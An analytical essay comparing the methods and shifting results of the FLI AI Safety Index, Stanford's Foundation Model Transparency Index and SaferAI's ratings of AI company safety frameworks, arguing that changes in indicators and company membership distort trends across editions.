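| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies assessed | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Survey questions | 85 | 34 | 34 | 35 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Indicators in total** | **42** | **33** | **35** | **37** |
| Risk assessment | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Current harms | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
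| Safety frameworks | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Governance and accountability | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Information sharing | 5 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Since July 2025, the institute has organised its evidence for the safety frameworks domain around criteria from the nonprofit SaferAI. Some of its evidence on existential safety comes from AI Lab Watch's list of research.

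All six of the original companies appear in every edition:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
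| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Average of these six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Average of all companies assessed | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |

The last two rows differ because the index added three companies that scored near the bottom, DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. The average of all companies is back where it started, although the six original companies have gained almost 0.4 points on average. Between the last two editions, the average of all companies fell by 0.28 points, of which 0.12 came from adding Mistral.

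### How stable the indicators have been

In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute writes that it keeps its indicators "largely stable across iterations" and can therefore track how each company's practices change. The indicators were largely stable in the latest update, which kept all 35 from December 2025 and added two.

Most of the index's indicators stayed the same between July and December 2025. In December, the Future of Life Institute counted 32 of 34 indicators as carried over, but the July list has only 33, and only 31 of those remained. The institute replaced two tests of how well models resist attack with a set of safety benchmarks, and added three indicators on voluntary commitments. It kept the survey questions the same so that answers would show change over time.

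The AI Safety Index did not keep its meaning between its first two editions, published in December 2024 and July 2025. The institute cut the list from 42 indicators to 33, and only about half of the 33 have a clear predecessor in the first edition. The indicators it dropped include those on carbon offsets, boards of directors and terms of service.

The domain now called information sharing changed most. In 2024 its five indicators covered lobbying, testimony to policymakers, leaders' statements about catastrophic risk, Stanford's transparency index and openness about safety tests. Six indicators replaced them, and only the one on leaders' statements clearly continues an earlier indicator. The others include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions given to a chatbot) and whether it reports to a G7 scheme on AI.

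Scores in this domain then jumped from 1.63 to 3.70 for Anthropic, from 0.88 to 3.00 for OpenAI and from 1.13 to 3.00 for Google DeepMind. These increases added about 0.35 to the overall scores of Anthropic and OpenAI, and 0.31 to Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's overall score rose by only 0.21, so its scores in the other five domains fell on balance. The companies may have become more open in those seven months, but the scores can't show whether they did, because the reviewers were grading different things.

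Even an indicator that is kept can change a grade if it moves to another domain. In July 2025, lobbying counted toward the governance score, and the reviewers gave it significant weight. By December, it had moved to information sharing. Anthropic's governance score then fell from 3.70 to 2.82, and xAI's from 1.85 to 1.20. Both had earned credit for supporting regulation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had lost marks for lobbying against it, all rose. The scores also changed for other reasons. Google DeepMind, for example, had shared details of its whistleblowing policy for the first time. But all five scores changed in the direction that moving the lobbying indicator would produce.

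DeepSeek is an even clearer case, because its score for current harms rose from 0.85 to 1.67 between the two 2025 editions, although the institute listed the same flagship model, R1, in both. In July the reviewers singled out the company for its high failure rates in adversarial testing, where testers try to get a model past its safeguards. By December the institute had dropped both of the outside attack tests because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It had also added notes on Chinese law, and the reviewers praised Chinese companies for the watermarks that the law requires on AI-generated content. Dropping the tests was sensible and the notes probably made the grading fairer, but neither change made R1 safer.

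The 2024 list included military, warfare and intelligence applications under governance. Both 2025 editions omitted this indicator. In 2026 the institute added a military indicator under current harms and presented it as new. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all abandoned their bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. The index therefore left out military use in the middle of the period when these companies were changing their policies on it.

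### What could explain the 2026 grades

The other new indicator of 2026 covers major safety incidents and how companies respond to them. It also belongs to current harms, so if the two additions had pulled grades down, that domain should show it. For the eight companies in both editions, the letters moved as follows between December 2025 and July 2026:

| Domain | Rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
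| Risk assessment | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Current harms | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Existential safety | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Information sharing | 2 | 0 | 6 |

More grades rose in current harms than in any other domain. OpenAI's grade in this domain rose from C- to C, so the new indicators can't explain its lower overall grade. Anthropic's rose from C+ to B-, although the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements". The reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which suggests that the indicator for military work has had little effect on grades so far.

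The incidents indicator probably lowered Meta's grade for current harms, which fell from D+ to D- even though the company's overall score rose. One reviewer called Meta notorious for problems with children's safety and cited a $375 million jury verdict against it.

xAI had the largest fall of the six original companies, from 1.17 to 0.65. The reviewers condemned it over reports that its Grok chatbot had mass-produced sexual images of children. Yet xAI had scored only 0.57 for current harms in December, so even a zero would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.1. An index that averages six domains has little room to punish a company for one very serious failure in a domain where it was already failing.

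A likelier cause is that xAI, for the first time, did not return the survey. Returning it is one of the indicators for information sharing, where xAI's grade fell from C to D. In December, xAI's answers had also given the reviewers unpublished details of how it handles whistleblowers, and in 2026 its governance grade fell from D to F. If the domain grades are rounded down like the overall ones, these two domains account for 0.23 to 0.40 of the 0.52 points that xAI lost. Some of that loss could reflect missing evidence about practices that had not changed.

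The survey can't fully explain why scores fell at the bottom of the table. DeepSeek has never returned it, and its score fell by 0.55, slightly more than xAI's. Z.ai returned it both times and still went from D+ to F in risk assessment. The reviewers say in their summary that companies in this group offer little or nothing to assess. Z.ai may have disclosed less about its newer model, or the panel may have become stricter about similar disclosures.

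One possible reason for greater strictness is that the grading sheets now include the relevant parts of state laws in California, New York and Illinois, alongside the European code of practice that the institute had added in December. The institute tells reviewers to treat these laws as context and not as thresholds, but reviewers may be less impressed by a voluntary practice after reading that a law requires it. This could have lowered the grades for risk assessment, but no published figure isolates the effect.

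The panel also changed. Robert Trager, an expert on international governance at Oxford, joined, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left. The Future of Life Institute fairly describes the panel's membership as "largely unchanged", but small changes in membership can matter when scores move only slightly.

OpenAI's score could have fallen by 0.03, as it did, without any reviewer changing their opinion of the company. Suppose that all reviewers grade every domain, that the six who stayed give OpenAI the same marks as before, and that Trager's marks match their average. The score would fall by that amount if the two who left had marked OpenAI 0.12 points higher than the others, which is less than half the distance between a C and a C+.

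Outsiders can't check whether this happened, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Four people have served on all four panels: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell. The institute could publish the average of their grades as a second series without revealing any individual's grades.

### When the letter moves more than the score

OpenAI's drop from C+ to C greatly exaggerates the change in its score, which fell from 2.31 to 2.28. The line between the two grades is at 2.3. Google DeepMind lost 0.07, more than twice as much, and kept its C with 0.01 to spare. If four people graded a domain, one of them changing a C to a B- would have added about 0.03 to OpenAI's overall score and restored the C+.

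OpenAI's domain grades also changed more than its total, which stayed nearly constant. The company fell from B to C+ in risk assessment and from C+ to C in governance, and rose one step in both current harms and existential safety. These changes are more informative than the overall letter, but the institute made them harder to measure in 2026 by publishing the domain grades only as letters. Anthropic's rise from C+ to B- in safety frameworks, for instance, could be as small as 0.05.

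Letter grades can also hide differences in score. An F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7, a band about twice as wide as the others. In July 2026, xAI and Mistral both received an F, although xAI's score was almost double Mistral's.

Ranks have a similar weakness, because a company's rank depends on other companies' scores as well as its own. The institute lists among its key findings that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between December and July, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In December, only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth. Meta's score did improve by 0.22, but Meta would have come fourth in July even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that score.

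The 2026 report also presents two grades inconsistently. Its scorecard gives OpenAI a C, but the results text gives it a C+, with the same score of 2.28. On existential safety, the text says that no company exceeds C-, while the highest grade in the table is D+. The statement is literally true, but most readers would take it to mean that some company had reached a C-, which none has in any edition. Anthropic's D+ only returns it to its 2024 grade, after two editions at D.

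### The case for expert grades

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to put public pressure on companies. Its president, Max Tegmark, said at the launch that the index would give the public "a clear picture of where these AI labs stand". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who sat on the first panel, argued in the *AI Safety Index* (2024) that such evaluations hold companies to their commitments and encourage competitors to adopt better practices.

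Absolute standards serve this purpose better than a ranking, because one company always comes first in a ranking. A C+ for the leader shows that the panel considers even the best company inadequate.

Expert judgement is also easy to defend when companies disclose so little. A yes-or-no checklist would record only that Meta's safety framework sets risk thresholds. The reviewers of December 2025 also noticed that these thresholds were the only ones based on outcomes, and that the trigger for action was too high.

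In its list of limitations, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in July 2025 that flexible weights "may introduce inconsistencies", and later editions describe a tension between giving experts discretion and keeping their grades consistent. Accepting some inconsistency in return for that discretion seems reasonable in a single edition. It is harder to justify when the institute invites readers to compare editions, as it did in 2026 by using arrows to mark which overall grades had risen or fallen since the last one.

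The institute acknowledges other limits on what the grades mean. Companies control most of the evidence, so reviewers often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and the institute has to assume that official reports are truthful. The index leaves out some important matters, such as spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely discuss them. In 2025 the institute acknowledged that the index's emphasis on self-regulation and openness might count against Chinese companies. In 2026 it added that the index's benchmarks probably understate current harms and that it plans to cover more of these harms, which would change the index's scope again.

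### Objections from outside

Mistral, a French company that came last in 2026, told the news site Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that customers can adapt the models and add their own safety controls. The company argued that it is also risky for a few firms to decide in private what is safe for everyone (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

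This objection is partly right. Reviewers have repeatedly criticised the release of weights because anyone can then remove the safeguards. The institute also counts it in a company's favour, as support for outside research, though two reviewers questioned this in December 2025. Releasing weights could therefore raise or lower a developer's score, depending on who is on the panel. But openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's result. The company has no safety framework, performed badly on safety benchmarks and didn't answer the survey, and it could do better on all three while still releasing its weights.

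Axios also cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but the absolute standards behind them are this panel's own, and a panel with different views might weight existential safety less and current harms more.

Some indicators also reflect the institute's own interests. One covers whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another, added in December 2025, covers whether the company endorsed a statement issued by the institute that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Signing might be good evidence of a company's attitude, but the indicator measures agreement with the institute's policy as much as safe conduct.

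Answering the survey is a weak guide to a company's conduct. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute lowered the transparency score of companies that didn't engage with the survey by one grade step. xAI did engage, and when asked whether it had an internal audit team, it replied, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings". It received the highest transparency score, 2.23, ahead of Anthropic's 1.63, partly because it had supported a California safety bill.

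### Whether companies have responded

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them had taken part in 2026, after very little interest at first. The number of replies rose from two to five. The increase shows that companies care about the index, or at least about their grade, but it doesn't show that they have become safer.

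The institute's advice to companies is a better test because the recommended actions are specific. In July 2025 the institute urged Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI already had. Anthropic had promised to do so by December and had done it by July 2026. Google DeepMind received the same advice and shared details in the survey, but had not published a full policy a year later. The institute also told xAI to improve its draft safety framework, and xAI published a finished one within months.

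These sequences are consistent with the index having influenced companies, but new state laws and the European code were pushing them in the same direction, and xAI had already promised a framework at an international summit in 2024. The evidence would be stronger if a company followed advice from the index that no law or earlier promise required, or named the index as its reason for acting.

Other evidence points the other way. In 2026 the reviewers found that the four leading companies had weakened their promises to pause development, despite three rounds of poor grades. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic as the only company that didn't train its models on users' conversations by default, but Anthropic changed that policy a month later. In the next edition, its score for current harms fell from 2.80 to 2.43, while its overall score rose.

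## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. A team led from Stanford University published three editions of the index. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025.

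The team concludes that companies became more open and then less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes scores as back at their 2023 level, and Stanford HAI announced the findings under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

The Stanford team's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 yes-or-no indicators of equal weight, whereas the Future of Life Institute's reviewers decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence matters. Stanford's method ought to make the index's editions easier to compare, but the team changed who supplied the answers in 2024, and changed most of the questions and many of the companies in 2025.

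### How a company earns its points

Each indicator covers one thing a company could disclose, such as the energy used to train a model or the company's policy on whistleblowers. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The indicators fall into three domains: upstream (the data, labour and computing power that go into a model), model (its properties, abilities and risks) and downstream (its distribution, use and effects). In 2025 the index had 12 indicators on the acquisition of training data and three on accountability, so data acquisition counted for four times as much.

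Companies earn points on the index for disclosing information, regardless of what it shows. A company that reports high carbon emissions earns the same point as one that reports low emissions.

Two team members score every indicator for every company independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people who each awarded points at random on 31% of the items, roughly the average before companies replied, would agree 57% of the time. Corrected for this chance agreement, the team's agreement is about 0.75, compared with an average of 0.52 on the same scale for the reviewers in the study by Bean and colleagues. This is good for an index, but the scorers still disagreed on ten or eleven items per company, so a change of two or three points in a company's score could depend on how the team settled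 them.

The team then sends each company its draft scores. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, mostly because of these replies, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The average rise was more than half the size of the 17-point fall between the last two editions.

### The rise from 37 to 58

The second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), kept all 100 indicators and the standard for earning each point. The average score rose 21 points. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, so changes in which developers were scored account for only about two points of the rise. Under the three-part split, nearly all of the rise counts as changed practice, but the evidence behind the scores also changed a great deal.

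In 2023 the team searched the web for what companies had published. In 2024 it asked each company to write a report addressing all 100 indicators. Companies could include information they had never made public, which the team then published. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it the average would have been about 44, so roughly two thirds of the rise came from disclosures that companies made through the index or in response to it.

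Some of the remaining seven points may come from documents that already existed in 2023 but that the researchers missed. In 2025, the team tested an AI agent against its own researchers on six companies. The agent found information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. Companies could contest their scores in 2023, which probably corrected some omissions but not all.

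AI21 Labs' score rose the most, from 25 to 75, and the team assessed the same model, Jurassic-2, both times. Between the assessments, the company released the first model card for Jurassic-2, a document describing the model and its performance, and disclosed the carbon emissions from training. OpenAI also kept the same model and gained one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

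Scores rose in 2024 both because companies became more transparent and because they got better at filling in the index's forms. The index measures what the public can find out, so a fact that first appears in an index report counts as much as one in a technical paper. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, reported that training its model had used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Outsiders could otherwise only have guessed at these figures. Across all companies, the score for computing power rose from 17% to 51%, largely because of such disclosures.

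The rise in the data labour score, from 17% to 50%, is less impressive because much of it came from developers stating that they used no outside workers to produce training data. That statement is useful, but it earned them points that other companies could earn only by revealing wages and working conditions. Among the 11 developers that made no such statement, the score was 36%. Of the companies that used outside workers, only Stability AI disclosed what it paid them.

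The rules also favoured companies that answered carefully. A company had to name the owner of its hardware explicitly to get the point for that indicator, even if it thought the answer was obvious. The team usually rounded up when a disclosure deserved half a point. Each company also chose which model to submit, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it might pick its most transparent model instead of its most important one. A company that learned these rules could raise its score without telling the public much more.

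Despite the reports, the score for access to training data, which exposes companies to copyright claims, fell from 20% to 7%. Companies mostly disclosed what was easy or flattering to disclose. For example, 12 of the 14 described their models' risks, but only five reported evaluating them for unintentional harm. The 2024 scores are good evidence of what companies will reveal when researchers ask them 100 specific questions, but weaker evidence that companies had become more open in their ordinary publications.

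### Why the team replaced the questions

The first paper, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), set out to show whether companies were becoming more or less transparent over time and promised to adjust the indicators as the industry changed. Those aims conflict, and in 2025 the team prioritized keeping the index current. It left nine indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones by rewriting, splitting or merging them, and wrote 55 new ones.

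The main reason was that some old indicators rewarded empty statements. One gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", which a company could earn with phrases as broad as "text generation". The new version requires developers to list the capabilities they specifically optimised for in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The team also tightened its standard for reproducible tests, so companies must now publish the code and prompts.

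The old list was also out of date. Developers now train models on synthetic data, which other models generate, and build agents that use software through shared protocols. The new list covers both, along with companies' internal organisation and their commitments to governments.

Some changes made points easier to earn. The team found that companies would not list all their data sources, so it now asks only for the five largest. A company that lacks a piece of information, such as the energy used by a rented data centre, can also earn a point by saying so and naming the supplier that has it.

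Merging indicators probably lowered scores even where companies disclosed as much as before. The old list gave separate points for disclosing a model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture. The new list gives a single point, and only to companies that disclose all five. A company that discloses everything except its model's size would have earned four of the five points under the old list but earns none under the new one. Average scores on basic information about the model fell from 89% to 38%, though the newer figure also covers harder items, such as the time and computing power a model needs to produce an answer.

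Anyone matching the two lists by name would mistake some changed indicators for unchanged ones. Twelve names appear word for word in both lists, but the team kept only nine indicators unchanged, so at least three have new content under an old name.

These changes probably made the index a better measure of useful transparency, but they also broke the series.

### The fall from 58 to 41

Six companies appear in all three editions, and another three appear in the last two:

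| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| **Average of the first six** | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | −10.8 |
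| **Average of these nine** | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| **Average of all companies assessed** | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |

(The text of the 2025 paper also gives 28 for Meta and 43 for Anthropic in one place, but only the scores above produce the published average.)

The nine companies in both editions lost 6.1 points on average. The other 11.1 points of the fall, almost two thirds of it, are a composition effect:

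| Percentage points | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed practice | +19 | Unknown |
| Changed indicators | 0 | Unknown |
| Changed practice and indicators together | +19 | −6 |
| Changed membership | +2 | −11 |
| Total change in the average | +21 | −17 |

The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged 62.6 points. One of them, the group behind the StarCoder model, had the highest score, 85. The four newcomers averaged 21.5. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney 14 each. DeepSeek and Alibaba were the first Chinese companies in the index, but the two American newcomers lowered the average more.

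The team had also changed how it chose companies for the index. In 2024 it scored only companies that submitted a report. It had approached xAI, which didn't submit one and so had no effect on the average. In 2025 the team wrote reports for six companies that hadn't submitted their own, including xAI. This gives a fuller picture of the industry, but the 2025 average of 41 includes companies that didn't submit reports, which the 2024 average of 58 left out.

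The number of companies submitting reports fell from 14 to seven, or from 74% to 30% of those approached by the Stanford team that runs the index (Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025)). The team reasonably treats the drop itself as a retreat from transparency, because declining to answer is a choice about openness. But the reasons varied. One company said its staff were too busy, and another did not consider itself an AI developer. Anthropic didn't write a report but discussed its scores with the team at length.

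The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. The same seven also reported in 2024, when they averaged 56. Their average fell by only two points because IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, which offset most of the losses at the other five companies, all of which fell, by 12 points on average.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored 54, against 25 for those that didn't. This could mean that writing a report raises a score, or that secretive companies don't write reports. The team tested this on six indicators where a report makes little difference because the information is inherently public, such as whether anyone can download the model's weights. Companies with their own reports still earned more points, 4.6 out of six against 3.5. Every company passed two of the six, so the scores on the other four were 2.6 and 1.5.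 The companies that didn't write reports seem to publish less, but the test is small, and the report itself probably raises scores too. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

Mistral is the hardest case to interpret. Its score fell 37 points, which accounts for about four of the 6.1 points that the nine companies lost on average. In 2024 Mistral wrote its own report about Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 the index team wrote the report about Medium 3, whose weights Mistral keeps private. The company became more closed with its newer model, but the lower score also reflects a different author and a different list of questions.

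Taking the split further requires a score for the nine companies on the shared indicators alone. The 2025 paper compares their disclosures on the nine unchanged indicators in words but gives no average score. It should be possible to calculate one, since the project's online repository has the 2024 scores for every indicator and company, and the newer transparency reports also cover each indicator separately. The result would be coarse, because losing one of the nine indicators would lower a company's score by 11 points. These nine indicators also may not represent the other 91.

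### Evidence of a real retreat

Individual disclosures are the best evidence that some companies became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, used 570 to 760 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its new model, Jamba, and referred readers to its suppliers' sustainability programmes. It also stopped disclosing how much data it had trained on.

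Other companies also disclosed less than before on other subjects. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. It explained in its GPT-4 documentation how reviewers and automated systems enforce its usage policies, but the equivalent document for its newer model, o3, contains very little about this. Meta described which behaviours it restricted in Llama 2, but published neither such a description nor a technical report for Llama 4.

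Changes to the indicators can't explain these cases, because the information is missing regardless of what the index requires for a point. But the cases are limited evidence of a general decline. Each compares an older model with a newer one, so the company has not withdrawn anything it published about the older model. The team also chose them as examples of regression and doesn't say how many disclosures improved on the same indicators.

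The yes-or-no scores can also stay the same when a company's disclosures become less precise. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported using 768 chips of one type and 2,048 of another. In 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60 to 40 between two manufacturers. The team notes that the 2025 disclosure is less precise but did not lower the score.

The range of results, from Mistral's loss of 37 points to IBM's gain of 31, also suggests that harder questions weren't the only cause. If the new questions had been equally harder for every company, most scores should have fallen by similar amounts. But they may have been harder for some companies than for others. A company that had earned many points with vague statements would lose more than one that had given details, even if neither changed what it published.

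Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta fell from first to last and OpenAI from second to fifth. The 2024 edition kept the original questions, and OpenAI had already slipped to fourth because other companies had improved, while Meta was second. Meta fell to last place when the questions changed, but the lack of a report on Llama 4 suggests that at least part of that fall reflected a real drop in transparency.

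The evidence supports the claim that Meta and OpenAI, and AI21 Labs on some important matters, told the public less about their 2025 models than about their earlier ones. That claim is narrower than the team's headline. Seven of the nine companies scored lower, with a median change of −6 points, but the new questions account for an unknown part of the decline. The data don't show that the industry as a whole became 17 points less transparent.

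The claim that scores have returned to their 2023 level is also doubtful. The six companies scored in every edition averaged 43 in 2025, seven points more than in 2023, even though the 2025 indicators were probably harder overall. However, the companies also had more chance to supply information in 2025, which would tend to raise their scores.

The team is more careful in the body of its paper than in the summary. It writes that differences in indicators, companies, reporting methods and models may all have contributed to the fall, and it compares the nine companies separately. But it doesn't report the average for those nine, which would have shown how much of the fall came from changes in which companies were included.

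### Companies that write for the index

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. IBM is also the clearest example of a company tailoring its answers to the index. In 2025 the team gave companies a sample answer for every indicator for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the samples' format.

An answer can copy a format and still be informative, in which case Goodhart's law does little harm. IBM disclosed six things that no other company did, including the sources of the data it licenses. It also estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Writer was the only other company to disclose its model's cost.

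Longer answers don't always contain more information. Anthropic repeated the same statement, that the information was proprietary, for 27 of the 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information for 33 indicators, and Google did the same for 30. Google sometimes gave specific reasons, such as the risk that attackers could tamper with its training data.

The strongest sign that the index itself makes companies more transparent is in what they disclose about protecting their models from theft. An earlier study of companies' promises to the White House found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing about how they protect their models' weights. In the 2025 edition of the index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and the index team says some did so because of the index. The new disclosures are real, although the two figures are not directly comparable because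 the studies cover different companies and use different standards.

The index is probably only one reason for the high scores at the top. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three leaders in 2025, all sell mainly to businesses, which want to know what a model contains before they build products on it. Some companies told the team in 2024 that they were taking part because customers had asked about transparency. A high score is also good advertising for such companies. The team discloses that the Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, and says these did not affect the results.

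The index gives a point for publishing a risk evaluation, whether the results are good or bad, so a company with a dangerous model could in principle score 100. This matters when others use the score as evidence of responsibility, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2024 by making the Stanford index one of its own indicators.

The EU's AI Act may raise the next set of scores. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Stanford team aligned its 2025 indicators with the official template for that summary. The team expects transparency to increase from the 2026 edition onwards. If it keeps the 2025 questions and follows the same companies, it can measure any increase much more reliably than it measured the fall.

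## SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, gives each AI company's safety framework a score from 0% to 100% based on what the company promises to do about severe risks. Stanford's index instead rewards disclosure. Two companies that published the same framework would get the same SaferAI score even if only one followed it.

AI Lab Watch covered a wider range of conduct, including safety research. Zach Stein-Perlman built and ran it alone, and stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

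### From 65 criteria to one percentage

SaferAI's paper of March 2026 assesses 12 companies on 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (for example, with security measures and safeguards) and governing the process. Scorers can give 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A company scores lower for writing "we may consider" than for "we will", because nobody can hold it to "we may consider".

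Each criterion has a weight within its group, each group has a weight within its dimension, and multiplying the weights gives the criterion's share. The calculation for Anthropic's score on identifying risks runs as follows:

| Criterion | Share of the dimension | Anthropic's score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the known risks | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Justifies leaving any out | 20% | 25% | 5.0 |
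| Searches for unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Publishes models of how harm could occur | 16% | 25% | 4.0 |
| Defines its method for making those models | 11.2% | 25% | 2.8 |
| Updates them after adversarial tests | 2.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Puts the most severe and likely risks first | 2.4% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Has outsiders check the models | 8% | 50% | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **26.4** |

Anthropic's other three dimensions came to 21%, 41% and 49%. The average of all four is 34%, the highest score in the paper.

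Some of the weights are odd. Explaining why a risk is missing from the framework counts for 5% of the overall score (a quarter of 20%). A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short counts for 3.25% (0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20). A promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference counts for less than 0.2%. All 12 companies scored zero on that promise, which barely lowered their overall scores. SaferAI published these weights along with more than 100,000 words explaining its scores, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the total.

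The criteria also measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company can earn credit for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to flag anything. The score also doesn't fall when a company breaks a commitment. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded them in cybersecurity tests, and the final framework in August no longer included them.

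SaferAI argues in its defence that a framework exists partly so that outsiders can hold a company to it, and they can't do that with a vague one, however careful the company is in private. California now fines companies up to $1 million per violation of their own published commitments. This strengthens the case for reading the frameworks closely, but it also gives companies' lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may". Scores could then fall across the industry even if companies' safety practices stayed the same.

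### Why two leaders fell in 2025

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024 and its second in July 2025. TIME reported the second round and some of the earlier scores:

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | above 35% | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 25–33% | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | at least 25% | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |

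The ranges follow from TIME's reporting. Only Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores fell, and xAI's and Meta's rose the most, so OpenAI gained no more than Meta's eight points and must have started at 25% or higher. Google DeepMind had been ahead of OpenAI, so it lost at least five points.

The scale changed between the two rounds. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's account of the original system, describes grades out of 5, with "strong" meaning anything above 4. That change is harmless by itself, since Meta's 14% converts to 0.7 out of 5. The change in evidence matters much more. In 2024 SaferAI credited companies for anything they had made public, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models, but in 2025 it read only the frameworks.

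SaferAI had good reasons for narrowing the evidence. Large companies publish more, which could inflate their scores, and an old paper may describe something the company no longer does. In a 2022 research paper, for example, Anthropic described open-ended adversarial testing, which looks for dangers nobody has listed in advance. Anthropic's framework doesn't promise such testing, so the company now gets 0% for seeking unknown risks, a group of criteria worth 5% of the overall score.

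This change would most hurt the score of a company with a lot of published research and a cautiously worded framework, such as Google DeepMind. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that the company had scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contain few solid commitments. This explains why the score is low under the new rules, but not why it fell, unless the company had made firmer commitments in 2024. Campos also criticised Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 without safety information, a failure of conduct that shouldn't affect a rating based only on frameworks.

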